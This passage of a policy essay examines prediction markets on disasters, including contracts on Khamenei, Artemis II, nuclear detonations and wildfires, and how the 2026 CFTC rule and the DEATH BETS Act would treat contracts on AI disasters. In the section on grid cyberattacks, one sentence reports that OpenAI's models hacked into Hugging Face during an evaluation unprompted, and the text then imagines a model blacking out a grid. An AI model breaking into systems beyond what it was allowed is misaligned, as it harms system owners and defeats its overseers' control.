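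If people take more precautions as the price rises, a correct price can still mislead officials. Suppose an AI disaster has a 40% chance if nobody reacts, and each extra cent on the price leads people to take precautions that cut the chance by 0.6 percentage points. The price settles at 25 cents, because the precautions taken at that price reduce the chance from 40% to 25%. An official who mistakes 25% for the risk without precautions, and drops them, faces a 40% risk.

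Scoring can also penalize forecasts that help prevent disasters. If a forecaster gives a disaster a 40% chance, the government acts on the forecast and no disaster happens, the Brier score is 0.16. A complacent colleague who said 4% scores 0.0016, a hundred times better, although the first forecast may have saved lives.

Conditional contracts, which Hanson wanted for the Middle East, are a partial answer. Traders could bet on whether an AI disaster will happen if a government requires licences for powerful models, and separately on whether one will happen if it does not. Prices of 4 and 40 cents, respectively, would show both the danger and the apparent benefit of the policy. If the government introduced licences, traders who had bet on disaster without them would get a refund, so they would make no profit from a correct warning that the government heeded.

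Climate forecasters face the same problem, because future temperatures depend on how much people cut emissions. *Joint-Outcome Prediction Markets for Climate Risks* suggests letting experts trade on combinations of greenhouse-gas concentration and temperature, so that readers could find the expected temperature for each concentration. The researchers tested the method on combinations of British rainfall and temperature, which they could check within months. A similar market on AI could combine policies with levels of harm, but it would spread the little trading there is across many more contracts.

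It would also miss quiet responses, such as a laboratory postponing a release because the price had alarmed its directors. Officials could still mistake correlation for causation in the prices, since governments may introduce licences because they already expect trouble. Asterisk reports that Metaculus has tried conditional questions, but that forecast users have not adopted them.

### Deciding whether AI caused it

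Existing questions show how much depends on the definition of a cause. Suppose an AI system at a chemical plant opens the wrong valve and 120 people die in the explosion, which does $300 million of damage. Investigators then discover that the night shift had switched off an alarm. Leaving deadlines aside, three questions on play-money or scored sites would treat the accident differently:

| Question | Rule that matters | Likely result |
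|---|---|---|
| Manifold, $1 billion of damage | Each death counts as $10 million; the AI must take part in the decision and be "sufficiently advanced" | Yes, if the question's creator thinks the system advanced enough |
| Metaculus, 100 deaths or $1 billion | The AI must behave unexpectedly; human negligence does not count | Probably No |
| Manifold, loss of control and $100 million | No if the system worked as designed or people misused it | Depends on what the designers intended |

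Human negligence contributes to many industrial accidents, so the Metaculus rule could exclude a large share of the disasters officials care about. But if the rule included every accident involving negligence, almost any accident in a plant that uses AI might count.

The definition of damage can be just as ambiguous. Manifold had a question on whether an AI-related disaster would kill a million people or do $1 trillion of damage before 2070. In early 2025, the sudden popularity of the Chinese model DeepSeek cut the value of technology shares by roughly $1 trillion. The question's rules did not explicitly exclude such a loss, though its creator presumably had something worse in mind.

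Traders have to price the uncertainty about how a contract will settle along with the chance of the disaster. If they think a disaster has a 10% chance, but that only half of such disasters would settle as Yes, they will pay about 5 cents, before interest, for a contract that pays $1. An official can't tell from the price alone whether traders believe this or see a 5% chance of a disaster that nobody could dispute.

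Contracts can be ambiguous even when real money is at stake. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) describes a contract on whether US forces would enter Iran by 30 April 2026, with $269 million in trading. On 3 April, US special forces entered the country during a rescue operation involving an F-15E fighter jet. Traders apparently doubted that this counted, and by 8 April the price of Yes had fallen to 0.2 cents. The contract settled as Yes the next day, paying those who had bought at that price about 500 times their stake.

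The argument in that case lasted six days. An inquiry into an AI disaster could take three years, during which the exchange would hold traders' money. In the ten-year example without interest, that delay would increase the width of the range of uncorrected prices from 32 cents to 40 cents.

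## Which disaster contracts are condemned and which are tolerated

According to *You can bet on climate disasters. Business is booming* (Hiar, 2026), Kalshi's customers traded $239 million on its climate markets in 2025. That trading drew little protest, but about $1.2 million of trading on the Los Angeles fires in January 2025 brought national condemnation on Polymarket. The amount of money clearly doesn't explain why people get angry about some disaster contracts and ignore others.

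### The Khamenei contract

Around 8 January 2026, Kalshi opened a market called "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?", with separate contracts for several deadlines. According to the summary on the trading page, a contract would resolve to Yes if Iran's leader left office before its deadline. Risch and Gliksman, two customers who later sued Kalshi, say in their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that they relied on that summary.

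The full rules contained Kalshi's exception for death, which settles the contract at the last price before the death. *Kalshi's Botched Khamenei Market Could Be A Problem* (O'Boyle, 2026) reports Kalshi's staff as saying that without this exception the market would be a contract on war or assassination, which they could not list.

If every trader understands the exception, it takes the risk of death almost entirely out of the price. Suppose the leader has a chance *a* of leaving office alive before the deadline and a chance *d* of dying in office first. A Yes contract pays $1 in the first case and its own last price, *P*, in the second. If the price stays steady until the death, then:

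*P* = *a* + *d* × *P*, so *P* = *a* ÷ (1 − *d*)

When *a* is 1%, the fair price is 1 cent if the leader is certain to live and only 1.25 cents if he has a 20% chance of dying. Nobody who follows the rules should pay 60 cents because of a rumour that he is dead.

Many people did not understand the rules. The first US and Israeli strikes came at 1:14 a.m. New York time on 28 February. Unconfirmed reports of Khamenei's death circulated all morning, while Kalshi kept the market on its front page and announced on X that the odds of his removal had surged to 68%. It also posted a notice that it would settle at the last price before "confirmed reporting of death". Since his death had not yet been confirmed, this implied that the higher price would count. Domer, a prominent trader, wrote, "This feels like you turned a non-death market into an actual death market." Kalshi later called its notice "grammatically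 ambiguous". It paused trading at 2:59 p.m. and closed the market shortly after 10 p.m.

Kalshi settled its contracts at the last price before the first strike, about 2 cents for the one ending on 1 March. Its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, said the company had refunded all fees and covered traders' net losses, at a cost of $2.2 million.

Adam Risch bought 329 of the March contracts at 10 cents on 18 February, paying $34.98 with fees. An ordinary Yes would have paid him $329, but at 2 cents each his contracts were worth $6.58. If Kalshi covered his loss as Mansour promised, he roughly broke even. He and Yonatan Gliksman sued for the full amount, arguing that death was the most foreseeable way for Khamenei to leave office. OutKick's *Kalshi Owes Bettors $54 Million On Ayatollah Khamenei's Death* recounts that another customer, who had seen winnings of $63,000 in the app, told The Washington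 Post he had been booking a ski trip when "they changed the rules". Kalshi had in fact published the exception from the start, but had done little to draw attention to it.

Outside the industry, people were angry that the market existed. Next Event Horizon's *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets* describes reactions ranging "from disgust to outrage". Mansour replied that Kalshi does not list markets directly tied to death, and that a change of leader in Iran matters for oil prices and national security. But O'Boyle points out that those effects are probably largest when a leader dies. The exception for deaths stops traders from hedging against a leader's death.

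The exception also didn't stop some traders from profiting from the killing. Kalshi seems to have paid late buyers back from its own funds instead of cancelling their trades. If so, someone who bought Yes at 2 cents on Friday and sold at 60 cents on Saturday would have kept the 58-cent profit.

Published figures for trading in this market run from $20 million to $54 million because they count different things. The $54 million in Risch and Gliksman's complaint covers all the deadlines from January until the halt. Next Event Horizon counted a little more than $30 million before Saturday 28 February and around $20 million on that day, which together come close to the complaint's total. Axios' *War is the new get-rich-quick play on prediction markets* (2026) reported a running total of $36 million the same day. Breen's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*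 gives $21.7 million without explaining what it covers. It may be that Saturday's trading or a single deadline.

None of these figures is the amount Kalshi owed, although OutKick treated the $54 million as a debt. Trading volume counts a contract every time it changes hands, so a person who buys on Monday and sells on Tuesday adds to the volume twice and is owed nothing afterward.

### How exchanges treat a death

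Polymarket's contract on Khamenei had no exception for death. It paid Yes if he resigned, lost his position or could not fulfil his duties, according to the rules reproduced by Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket's trades. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026) reported that traders had put more than $115 million into the version ending on 28 February and were still waiting for their money on 3 March. They were arguing over whether credible news organisations had agreed on his death before the deadline.

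Two smaller American sites also let people win money from Khamenei's death. Gemini, which the CFTC regulates, settled its contracts on whether he would remain supreme leader as No. PredictIt, which runs small political markets for academic research, paid people who had bet that he would leave office by 1 May. Breen describes both settlements and mentions no outcry over either, which suggests that paying out on a death is not enough by itself to cause a scandal.

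Kalshi had applied its exception for death unevenly. In late August 2025, when rumours spread online that President Trump had died, Kalshi and Polymarket both opened contracts on whether he would be "out as President" by the end of the year. The two contracts soon attracted $1.5 million, according to White's *Trump Jr.-advised prediction markets invite bets on president’s demise*. Kalshi excluded death from its contracts on Trump and on Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, but not from its contract on the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell.

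On 2 March 2026, two days after the killing of Khamenei, Kalshi filed an amendment that put the exception into its general rulebook. It now covers any contract whose main subject dies, and Kalshi can halt trading as soon as it reasonably believes a death has happened or is imminent. This should prevent another afternoon of confused buying, but it won't satisfy people who object to what the contract is about.

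### Three contracts that Polymarket withdrew

On 20 January 2026 Polymarket began taking bets on "Artemis II explodes?", about NASA's crewed flight around the Moon. The price of Yes reached 8 cents. After a public backlash, Polymarket renamed the contract and said it concerned a "potential booster-stage rupture", not the astronauts' safety. It then withdrew the contract. Six Democratic senators responded in a letter to the CFTC that a ruptured booster would very probably injure or kill the crew, and they worried that the contract rewarded sabotage (Senator Schiff's office, 2026).

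The nuclear contract, "Nuclear weapon detonation by...?", offered three deadlines in 2026 and counted tests as well as attacks. On 3 March, the fourth day of the Iran war, Polymarket posted on X that the market gave a 22% chance of a detonation that year. People were appalled, and Polymarket deleted the post and took down the contract. The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026) found at least $650,000 of trading in a saved copy of the page, while the Daily Dot reported $847,000 and 404 Media close to $1 million. The totals may differ because they were recorded at different times.

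404 Media reported that the contract had been up for only a few hours, but O'Boyle describes it as long-running. Polymarket had offered the same bet before. According to TodayOnChain's *Polymarket shelves nuclear detonation markets after outcry*, traders put nearly $700,000 into a version for 2023 and over $1.7 million into one for 2025, and both ran until they settled as No.

A month later, Iran shot down a US fighter jet. While Iranian forces searched for an injured officer hiding in the mountains, Polymarket let people bet on the day of his rescue. Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman and former Marine, wrote that the missing man could be a neighbour or a friend, and that "people are betting on whether or not they'll be saved" (Fortune, 2026). Less than three hours later, Polymarket announced that it had removed the contract (Military Times, 2026). It apologised and said it was investigating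 how the contract had got past its safeguards.

The rescue contract fits poorly with the theory that people condemn bettors for hoping for harm. People who bought Yes wanted the officer home sooner. Only those who bought No had a reason to hope he would stay in danger, but Moulton did not distinguish between them. He objected to people treating the search as something to bet on.

### Captured towns and burning neighbourhoods

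Far more lives were at stake in Polymarket's contract on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad by 15 November 2025. Some Yes bettors made profits of up to 33,000%, which meant they paid about a third of a cent for each dollar they won. The six senators complained about the contract in February 2026, three months after it settled. They called it a bet on war, but their main evidence of its dangers was the altered map that appeared just before the payout. Polymarket has taken bets on the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and has not stopped offering contracts on war.

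Soon after the Los Angeles fires broke out on 7 January 2025, Polymarket's customers could bet on how many acres the Palisades Fire would burn by Friday and whether it would reach Santa Monica by Sunday (Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, *The Ethics of Prediction Markets and Wildfires*). By 9 January, when Rogelberg (2025) criticised the bets in *Polymarket users are hoping to profit from the devastation in California*, the fires had killed at least five people and forced more than 100,000 to leave their homes. Tyler Austin Harper, who teaches environmental studies at Bates College, called such betting "depraved".

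Trading continued, and by mid-month the contracts still open accounted for $831,000 of the roughly $1.2 million total. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, later told CBS News that the company had chosen a few markets that seemed the most informative, and that they were "really small". Futurism's *Hot Streak* reports that Polymarket offered fewer wildfire contracts in the following months. But a columnist complained in the Deseret News (2026) that by July 2026 it was advertising 100 of them.

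The columnist also attacked Wyldfyre, a planned site for bets on California's fires. Wyldfyre took its website offline after *Will betting on wildfires lead to arson?* (Mohr, 2026) reported the objections of people who had lost their homes. According to a later letter from senators, the site accepted only simulated bets, so people seem to have condemned a disaster market that involved no money. But some of them may not have known that. The Deseret News columnist wrote as if its customers could get rich.

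Nine senators sent that letter to the CFTC on 3 August 2026 (Senator Merkley's office, 2026). One of them, Ron Wyden, had helped to end the Policy Analysis Market 23 years earlier. They mentioned war and disasters in general, but all their questions were about wildfires. They asked whether the CFTC was considering a ban on wildfire contracts at registered exchanges, whether bets on a fire's length, growth or destruction could be in the public interest, and what it planned to do about foreign sites. They acknowledged that the bets seemed to be available only on Polymarket's offshore site.

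Jeff Merkley, who initiated the letter, explained his concern: "You have the ability of human action to influence the outcome." Pietruska made the same point in the report that the Jewish World Review republished, contrasting wildfires with hurricanes and floods. Prosecutors have charged a man with starting the blaze that became the Palisades Fire, but officials have not suggested that betting was the motive. In a lawsuit, the federal government blames a power company's equipment for the other major fire, the Eaton Fire.

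### Hurricanes, heat and disease

Contracts on the weather attract much more money. People have traded hundreds of millions of dollars on Kalshi's forecasts of the daily high temperature in seven American cities. They can also bet on whether warming will pass 2°C before 2050, though Pietruska found that such long-term contracts had drawn almost no press attention. Polymarket has taken bets on whether a Category 5 hurricane will hit the US mainland in 2026, with the odds at 16% in mid-March. The changes Kalshi reported to the CFTC for its contract on hurricane strength were to its name, its expiry date and the hour at which trading stops.

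Most markets on disease totals are small. The flu markets that Dudley and Magdaleno studied were so thinly traded that few people would have had occasion to object to them. The hantavirus contract was an exception, with much more trading.

These contracts have critics too. Boyd wants exchanges to remove contracts on hurricanes and measles, and the Deseret News columnist objects to betting on drought. But their objections have not led to anything like the withdrawal of the nuclear contract.

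### What separates the two groups

The table compares the main cases. Several entries are matters of judgement.

| Contract | Identifiable people in danger | Could someone cause it? | Crisis under way | Who might need a hedge | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khamenei's removal | Yes | Yes | From 28 February | Oil traders | Kalshi halted trading and settled at the earlier price |
| Rescue of the officer | Yes | Partly | Yes | Nobody | Withdrawn within hours |
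| Artemis II explosion | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps contractors | Renamed, then withdrawn |
| Nuclear detonation, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes, in June 2025 | Hardly anyone | Ran to the end |
| Nuclear detonation, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Hardly anyone | Withdrawn |
| Capture of Myrnohrad | No | Yes | Yes | Local businesses | Paid out |
| Los Angeles fires | Residents | Yes | Yes | Homeowners, insurers | Trading continued |
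| Hurricane strength or landfall | Not until a storm nears | No | Sometimes | Homeowners, insurers | Trading continues |
| Daily temperature | No | No | No | Energy companies | Trading continues |

All the condemned contracts concerned something that a person could cause or prolong, which nobody can do with a hurricane. This fits Merkley's explanation, but a person's ability to affect the outcome can't be the only thing that matters. In March 2026, prices on Polymarket implied a 57% chance that the climate activist Greta Thunberg would be arrested by the end of June. Hiar pointed out that she could buy Yes and then break the law on purpose. That contract had attracted only $38,000, and its outcome didn't put anyone's life at risk.

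During the war with Iran, Polymarket removed the contract on the missing officer but kept others, including one on whether Iran would lose control of Kharg Island, the site of its main oil terminal. That contract was still listed on 24 April, according to a copy that Vindman, Downing and colleagues attached to a letter from members of Congress. An invasion of the island could have killed many more Americans than one failed rescue, but nobody knew who would die there, whereas the officer was a particular man whose comrades were looking for him. Defector suggested that the rescue contract caused special anger because it involved members of the US military.

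It is less clear how much a current emergency matters. The nuclear contracts for 2025 and 2026 were bets on the same question, and the earlier one attracted more money. It stayed open through June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. In March 2026 the United States was at war with Iran again, but this time Polymarket had just advertised the price on X, and people were already angry about the bets on Khamenei. The publicity may therefore have mattered more than the war. An emergency is not necessary, since people objected to the Artemis II contract before the rocket launched.

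A real need to hedge does little to protect a contract from condemnation. A homeowner in Altadena had as good a reason to insure against fire as one in Florida has to insure against wind, yet people condemned the fire contracts and mostly ignored the hurricane ones. Forgoing fees doesn't seem to help the exchange either. Polymarket charged none when people were angry about its fire contracts, while Kalshi would have collected about $500,000 in fees on the Khamenei market if it hadn't refunded them.

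Whether Polymarket withdraws a contract may depend partly on how much money it would lose. Even $1 million of trading on a nuclear detonation was less than a quarter of one percent of what its customers bet on geopolitics in the week ending 1 March. Removing every contract on the Iran war would have cost it much more. But the wildfire contracts were also small, and Polymarket kept them.

These cases are a poor sample. People know about them because a journalist or a politician complained, and thousands of other contracts may share the same features unnoticed. Almost all the condemned contracts were on Polymarket's international site, which lists subjects that Kalshi avoids. The features also tend to occur together, since a war involves human intent, continuing violence and, often, victims whose names people know. Pairs of similar contracts are more informative than the totals, and they suggest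 that recognisable victims and, more tentatively, publicity make condemnation more likely. An experiment could test each feature by changing only that feature in the descriptions shown to different people, as Inbar and colleagues did for earthquake bonds.

### Contracts on AI

AI was one of Polymarket's trending categories in February 2026, along with Iran and the Olympics. The best-known complaints about AI contracts on the commercial exchanges are that insiders cheated by betting on product launches. Those complaints don't involve anyone's death.

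Questions about deadly AI accidents, such as those on Metaculus and Manifold, use scores or play money, so they are weak evidence of how people would react to betting real money on them. The nuclear contracts are probably a better guide. A contract on whether AI will kill a hundred people before 2032 has no identifiable victims today and might trade for years without much protest. If an AI system then caused an explosion at a chemical plant, traders would be betting on whether rescuers would find enough bodies to bring the death toll to a hundred. Journalists would quote the contract's price beside photographs of the missing, and the exchange would face pressure to remove it just when officials most wanted to know what traders expected next.

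Some AI contracts would draw objections sooner than others. A contract on whether a particular hospital's AI system will kill a patient resembles the one on Artemis II, because the people at risk are easy to picture and a member of staff could cause the failure. The theft of model weights has no immediate victims, so a contract on it would more likely provoke the complaints about cheating that followed bets on product launches.

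## Where the law draws the line, and where contracts on AI disasters would fall

So far, public anger has done more than the law to remove disaster contracts. Polymarket withdrew its bets on a nuclear detonation and on the missing officer without waiting for a regulator to rule. But US law applies to such contracts on registered exchanges, and in late 2026 both the CFTC and the Senate tried to clarify that law.

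### The Special Rule and the stricter regulation of 2011

Congress passed the Special Rule in 2010, as part of its reforms after the financial crisis. Under the rule, the CFTC first decides whether a contract involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity that is unlawful under federal or state law. It can also add similar activities to this list by regulation, according to the wording in Mondaq's *Rewriting the Rulebook*. If the contract does involve one of these activities, the CFTC "may determine" that it is contrary to the public interest, and then no registered exchange may list it. The rule therefore allows the CFTC to ban bets on war but does not require it to.

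The CFTC's 2011 regulation was stricter. It said that exchanges "shall not list" contracts involving the five activities, as Milbank's *CFTC Proposes a Comprehensive Framework for Prediction Markets* (2026) points out. Another law firm, Cahill, notes that the regulation did not define the activities or specifically require the public-interest analysis, and that nearly every attempt to apply it led to a dispute.

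One of those disputes was over Kalshi's election contracts. The CFTC argued in 2023 that betting on an election was itself gaming, and was unlawful in some states. A court ruled for Kalshi in 2024 because it looked at the event instead of the bet, and an election is neither a game nor a crime. The CFTC now agrees, reasoning in its June 2026 proposal that if staking money counted as gaming, every event contract would involve gaming.

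In 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, read the 2011 regulation literally, as a complete ban on gaming contracts. On that reading, the regulation also bans every contract involving war or terrorism. According to *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot* (Sieroty, 2026), the judges said their interpretation would hold until the CFTC amended the regulation. Kalshi's attorney, who works for Milbank, wrote to the court that the CFTC's new rule had removed the basis for the ban.

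In 2024, under its previous leadership, the CFTC had proposed declaring all contracts in the five categories contrary to the public interest. Its new chairman, Michael Selig, withdrew that plan in February 2026, proposed a different one in June and completed it on 4 December.

### When a contract "involves" war

Under the CFTC's new rule, a contract involves war only if it settles on whether an act of war happens, how far it extends, or something that occurs within it. A contract that merely relates to a war is outside the rule. The CFTC proposed this test in June and kept it in the final rule, according to EconoTimes and Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026).

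The worked examples in the June proposal's new Appendix F are the best guide to how the test would work, although an exchange would have to check each one against the final version. A contract on whether a foreign government will hit a certain city with missiles this quarter involves war, but a contract on whether Brent crude oil will close above $120 a barrel does not, even though a war could easily push the price that high. Likewise, the proposed rule covers a contract on conflict in the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, but not one on the volume of oil passing through it.

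Many contracts can settle as Yes in several ways, only some of them violent. The CFTC proposed to treat such a contract as involving war, terrorism or assassination unless its terms exclude the violent routes. Under the proposal, a contract on whether a foreign leader will be "out of office" by a certain date would count as involving assassination unless it paid only for electoral defeat, resignation, constitutional removal, a negotiated departure or natural death.

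Kalshi's contract on Khamenei doesn't fit either version neatly. Because the contract makes an exception for death, a killing doesn't make Yes win, but it determines when everyone is paid and at what price. Kalshi would be safer listing the permitted ways for Yes to win.

The examples are hard to reconcile. The CFTC says that a contract on whether a foreign facility will still be functioning on a given date involves war, because someone could bomb the facility. But a naval blockade could cut the flow of oil through Hormuz just as directly. For Brent, the CFTC explains that the contract settles on a measurement published by a futures exchange. If that is the principle, an exchange can often stay outside the rule by basing a contract on a statistic that a disaster would move, rather than on the disaster itself.

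### The public-interest factors and the 90-day review

The CFTC can block a contract that involves one of the five activities only if the contract also fails the public-interest test. According to EconoTimes, the CFTC will weigh the contract's value for hedging and price discovery, the risk of manipulation, problems with settlement, misuse of confidential information, and the strain on an exchange's compliance staff.

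In June the CFTC explained how these factors apply to violence. Much of its reasoning matches that of critics of disaster markets. It argues that contracts on war could tempt people with security clearances to trade on secrets, and could tempt foreign spies to approach them. Somebody planning an attack could also buy No to make the target look safe. The CFTC says a private expert who uncovers an assassination plot should alert the authorities rather than trade on it. It also states flatly that profiting from a potential assassination is contrary to the public interest, a moral objection that doesn't depend on any of these risks.

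The weakest part of the argument is the claim that these contracts have "very little informational value". The CFTC reasons that people who know about an attack cannot legally trade. But Fan and colleagues' study of Polymarket suggests that prices give some warning of geopolitical events. It is also hard to argue both that the prices contain little information and that they leak secrets. The CFTC's better argument is that people with such information should give it to the authorities privately.

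Among the factors that count in an exchange's favour are that it keeps likely insiders out and that a ban might push traders to foreign sites with less supervision. The CFTC wrote in June that direct hedging was "of limited importance", and that it mattered more whether businesses could use the price when making decisions. That weakens the argument that disaster contracts are a form of insurance, but it helps defenders who value the contracts mainly for their forecasts.

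Contracts on violence will rarely survive all this. The CFTC expects to find those that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war contrary to the public interest in the overwhelming majority of cases, EconoTimes reports. A review has to begin within 10 days of listing, and then follows a timetable:

- By day 15, the exchange receives the CFTC's concerns in writing.
- By day 30, the exchange may reply and offer changes or safeguards.
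- By day 60, the CFTC's director of market oversight may send the commissioners a recommendation.
- By day 70, the exchange may respond to it.
- By day 90, the commissioners may issue a final order.

If they issue no order, the contract may stay. The exchange can also ask for or agree to an extension.

This timetable suits a contract that runs for years, but it is much too slow for one like Polymarket's on the missing officer. If a registered exchange had listed that contract, the search could have ended before the CFTC sent its first letter. For contracts this short, the rule works mainly by discouraging exchanges from listing them.

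The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so not before February 2027.

### The DEATH BETS Act

On 19 November 2026 the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, S. 4035 (the Discouraging Exploitative Assassination, Tragedy, and Harm Betting in Event Trading Systems Act), which would remove the CFTC's discretion. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, sponsored the bill. It was the first bill on prediction markets to pass either chamber, according to Grigera Naón.

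The bill would stop registered exchanges from listing or clearing two categories of event contract. According to Project Euthyna's *Senate passes DEATH BETS Act* (2026), the first consists of contracts that expressly reference terrorism, assassination or war. Together, the two categories also cover US military operations and an individual's death. The bill has no public-interest test for these subjects, so a future CFTC could not allow a particular war contract, however useful its price, as it could under the Special Rule.

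The bill's wording differs from the CFTC's test in ways that matter to anyone drafting a contract:

| Contract | CFTC's June proposal | DEATH BETS Act |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign leader dies of natural causes | Not assassination | Banned, as a contract on an individual's death |
| US troops deliver aid after an earthquake | Not war, because disaster relief is not belligerent | Possibly banned, as a US military operation |
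| A power station stops working, "except through war" | Not war, because the terms exclude it | Possibly banned, because the terms mention war |

The last row shows a conflict. To satisfy the CFTC, an exchange should name the violent causes that don't count, but naming them might amount to an express reference to war under the bill. A court would probably not read the bill so literally, since the exclusion serves the bill's purpose, but a cautious exchange might prefer not to take the risk.

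Schiff had given some of his reasons in the February letter about the Artemis II and Myrnohrad contracts, in which he and other senators warned of sabotage and tampering. The word "exploitative" in the bill's title adds the older objection that making money from these events is wrong even if nobody tampers with anything.

Kalshi says it doesn't list markets directly tied to death, so the bill would change little for it on that subject. Polymarket has defended its war contracts as a way for people in danger to get answers. That defence would carry some weight in a CFTC review, where the usefulness of the price is one of the factors, but none under the bill.

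The Senate took the bill out of the Agriculture Committee by unanimous consent and passed it by voice vote, so no senator had to put a position on record. The quick passage suggests that hardly anyone in the Senate wants to defend betting on death, but it doesn't show that senators had thought through the wording. The bill next goes to the House of Representatives (Tupikova, 2026, *Senate Passes DEATH BETS Act on War and Death Contracts*). If the House doesn't pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

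Some other bills target sports contracts. A bill that Representative Ritchie Torres introduced in January 2026, after the capture of Maduro, would bar federal officials from trading contracts about government action when they have inside information. It would have applied to a White House aide who knew that the government was about to restrict an AI model, but not to the laboratory's staff.

### Six contracts on AI disasters

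None of these laws mentions AI. The table applies them to six possible contracts. It applies the CFTC's test using the examples in the June proposal. Several entries are judgements that a court or regulator could reject.

| Contract | CFTC's test | DEATH BETS Act |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system causes 1,000 deaths | Within the rule, unless the terms exclude war, terrorism and assassination | Depends on the meaning of "an individual's death" |
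| An AI-enabled terrorist attack | Within the rule, and very likely to fail | Banned |
| An AI-enabled cyberattack on a power grid | Within the rule in most versions | Unclear if the terms don't mention terrorism or war |
| Insured AI losses pass $1 billion | Probably outside | Probably allowed |
| A laboratory files a critical incident report | Outside | Allowed |
| A listed laboratory's shares fall by 30% | Outside, but securities law applies | Allowed |

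A contract on whether an AI system will cause a thousand deaths could resolve Yes because of a fault at a chemical plant, but also because the system helped a terrorist make a virus or guided missiles in a war. Under the CFTC's approach to contracts that can resolve Yes in several ways, the possibility of terrorism or war brings the whole contract within the rule. The exchange could exclude deaths from those causes, but the price would then omit part of the risk. If the total chance of such a disaster is 6%, and terrorism and war account for 4 percentage points of that, the permitted contract should trade at about 2 cents. An official who read that price as the total risk would underestimate it by two-thirds.

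Deaths in an industrial accident might also count as the result of unlawful activity, one of the five categories, if the plant's managers broke safety law. But the CFTC's approach to mixed causes lists only terrorism, war and assassination, so a contract on an ordinary industrial accident probably falls outside the categories. If the approach also included unlawful activity, it would cover every contract on the size of a wildfire, because the fire might be arson.

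The Senate's bill raises a different doubt, which is whether "an individual's death" covers a contract on a thousand deaths. Under the Dictionary Act, a general US statute on interpretation, the singular normally includes the plural, which favours a ban. But the phrase most naturally describes a bet on a particular person, like the ones on Khamenei. If it meant any death, exchanges would also have to drop contracts on the death toll of a hurricane or an epidemic. The word "tragedy" in the bill's title suggests that the sponsors might welcome this, but a title is weak evidence of what a provision means. Congress could settle the question by writing either "a named individual" or "one or more individuals".

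**A contract on a terrorist attack** is the easiest case. It settles on terrorism and refers to it expressly, so the bill would ban it and the CFTC would almost certainly block it. The attackers' use of AI makes no difference. The CFTC's definition of terrorism covers attacks abroad, and an attack inside the United States would count as unlawful activity.

**A cyberattack on a power grid.** The CFTC gives an example very close to this one, a contract that pays if a cyberattack shuts down electricity transmission in a certain place for more than 24 hours and a US government agency attributes the attack to a politically motivated or state-sponsored actor. The CFTC classifies this as terrorism, which it defines to include attacks that cause serious disruption without physical force.

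The analysis is different if the attackers are criminals who black out a city to demand a ransom. They are coercing people, but they may have no political or social cause, so the attack might not be terrorism. If the grid is in the United States, the attack is still a federal crime and the contract falls within the rule. If the grid is abroad, it is less certain that the rule covers the contract.

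One version of the contract would cover attacks that no human intended. OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face during an evaluation, though nobody had ordered a crime. If a model shut down a grid in the same way, it would have no political motive in the ordinary sense, and US computer-crime law generally requires a person who acted intentionally. A contract limited to such cases might fall outside all five categories. It would also be very hard to settle, because somebody would have to show that no human had intended the attack. The Senate's bill might not apply to any version whose terms avoid the words "terrorism" and "war", since the first category requires an express reference. If so, the bill would allow the contract that the CFTC uses as an example of terrorism.

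**Insured losses.** This contract settles on a published total of insured losses, such as an estimate from a company that collects insurers' claims. The total resembles the oil price in the CFTC's Brent example, although it records the harm more directly. Terrorism could add to the total, but the exchange could reduce that problem by counting only losses under policies that exclude war and terrorism. Many policies already exclude war.

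Even if the CFTC decided that the rule covered the contract, the contract would have a good chance of passing the public-interest review. The June proposal treats contracts on general crime rates much more leniently than contracts on specific crimes, partly because crime rates are useful to insurers and betting on them gives nobody much reason to commit a particular offence. The same reasoning applies to a contract on total national losses from AI, unless the total is close to the threshold and one large claim would decide the outcome.

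A contract on whether a laboratory will send California a critical incident report settles on a lawful administrative act, even if the incident itself is terrible. The CFTC's closest example is a contract on whether airports will tighten their security screening, which does not count as involving terrorism. But a contract on whether the laboratory will miss the state's 15-day deadline would settle on a breach of state law, so the CFTC could review it as a contract involving unlawful activity.

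The main obstacle is the risk of manipulation. California keeps the reports confidential, so a contract on a named laboratory would depend on the company announcing that it had filed one. A few managers would control both the filing and the announcement, and the CFTC could object to the contract on that ground without using the Special Rule. A contract on the state's anonymised yearly total would be much harder to manipulate.

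**A fall in the shares.** A share price has no more to do with the five categories than the price of oil does. But the CFTC does not have exclusive authority over derivatives on a single company's shares, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates most of them. Kalshi therefore could not simply list this contract the way it lists one on the weather. The contract would add little anyway, because people can already use put options to bet legally on a failure at a publicly traded laboratory, provided they don't use inside information.

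The laws restrict contracts about deliberate attacks the most and those about money and paperwork the least. This roughly matches the risk that a bettor would cause the event, but it matches the needs of officials less well. A forecast of AI-enabled terrorism could help them decide whether to release or restrict a model, while a forecast of a fall in share prices would be less useful because the fall could have many causes other than AI.

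### What the American rules do not reach

The CFTC's rule and the Senate's bill apply to registered exchanges, and Polymarket's international site, which listed nearly all the contracts that caused outrage, is not registered. If the bill becomes law, a contract on an AI-enabled attack could still appear there, outside the CFTC's daily supervision. A US ban would still keep such contracts out of brokerage apps such as Robinhood, which offer event contracts to millions of Americans. But the people most likely to misuse such contracts are also likely to tolerate the inconvenience of a foreign site.

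State law is less predictable. The Ninth Circuit held that Kalshi's sports contracts were sports wagers, not swaps, so Nevada could apply its gambling regulations to them. Sieroty reports that the court sent the question of election contracts back to a lower court. Federal law defines one kind of swap as a payment that depends on an event with "a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". An AI disaster would more obviously have such consequences than a basketball game does, so contracts on AI disasters should have a stronger claim to federal protection. An exchange could still have to argue this in several states at once.

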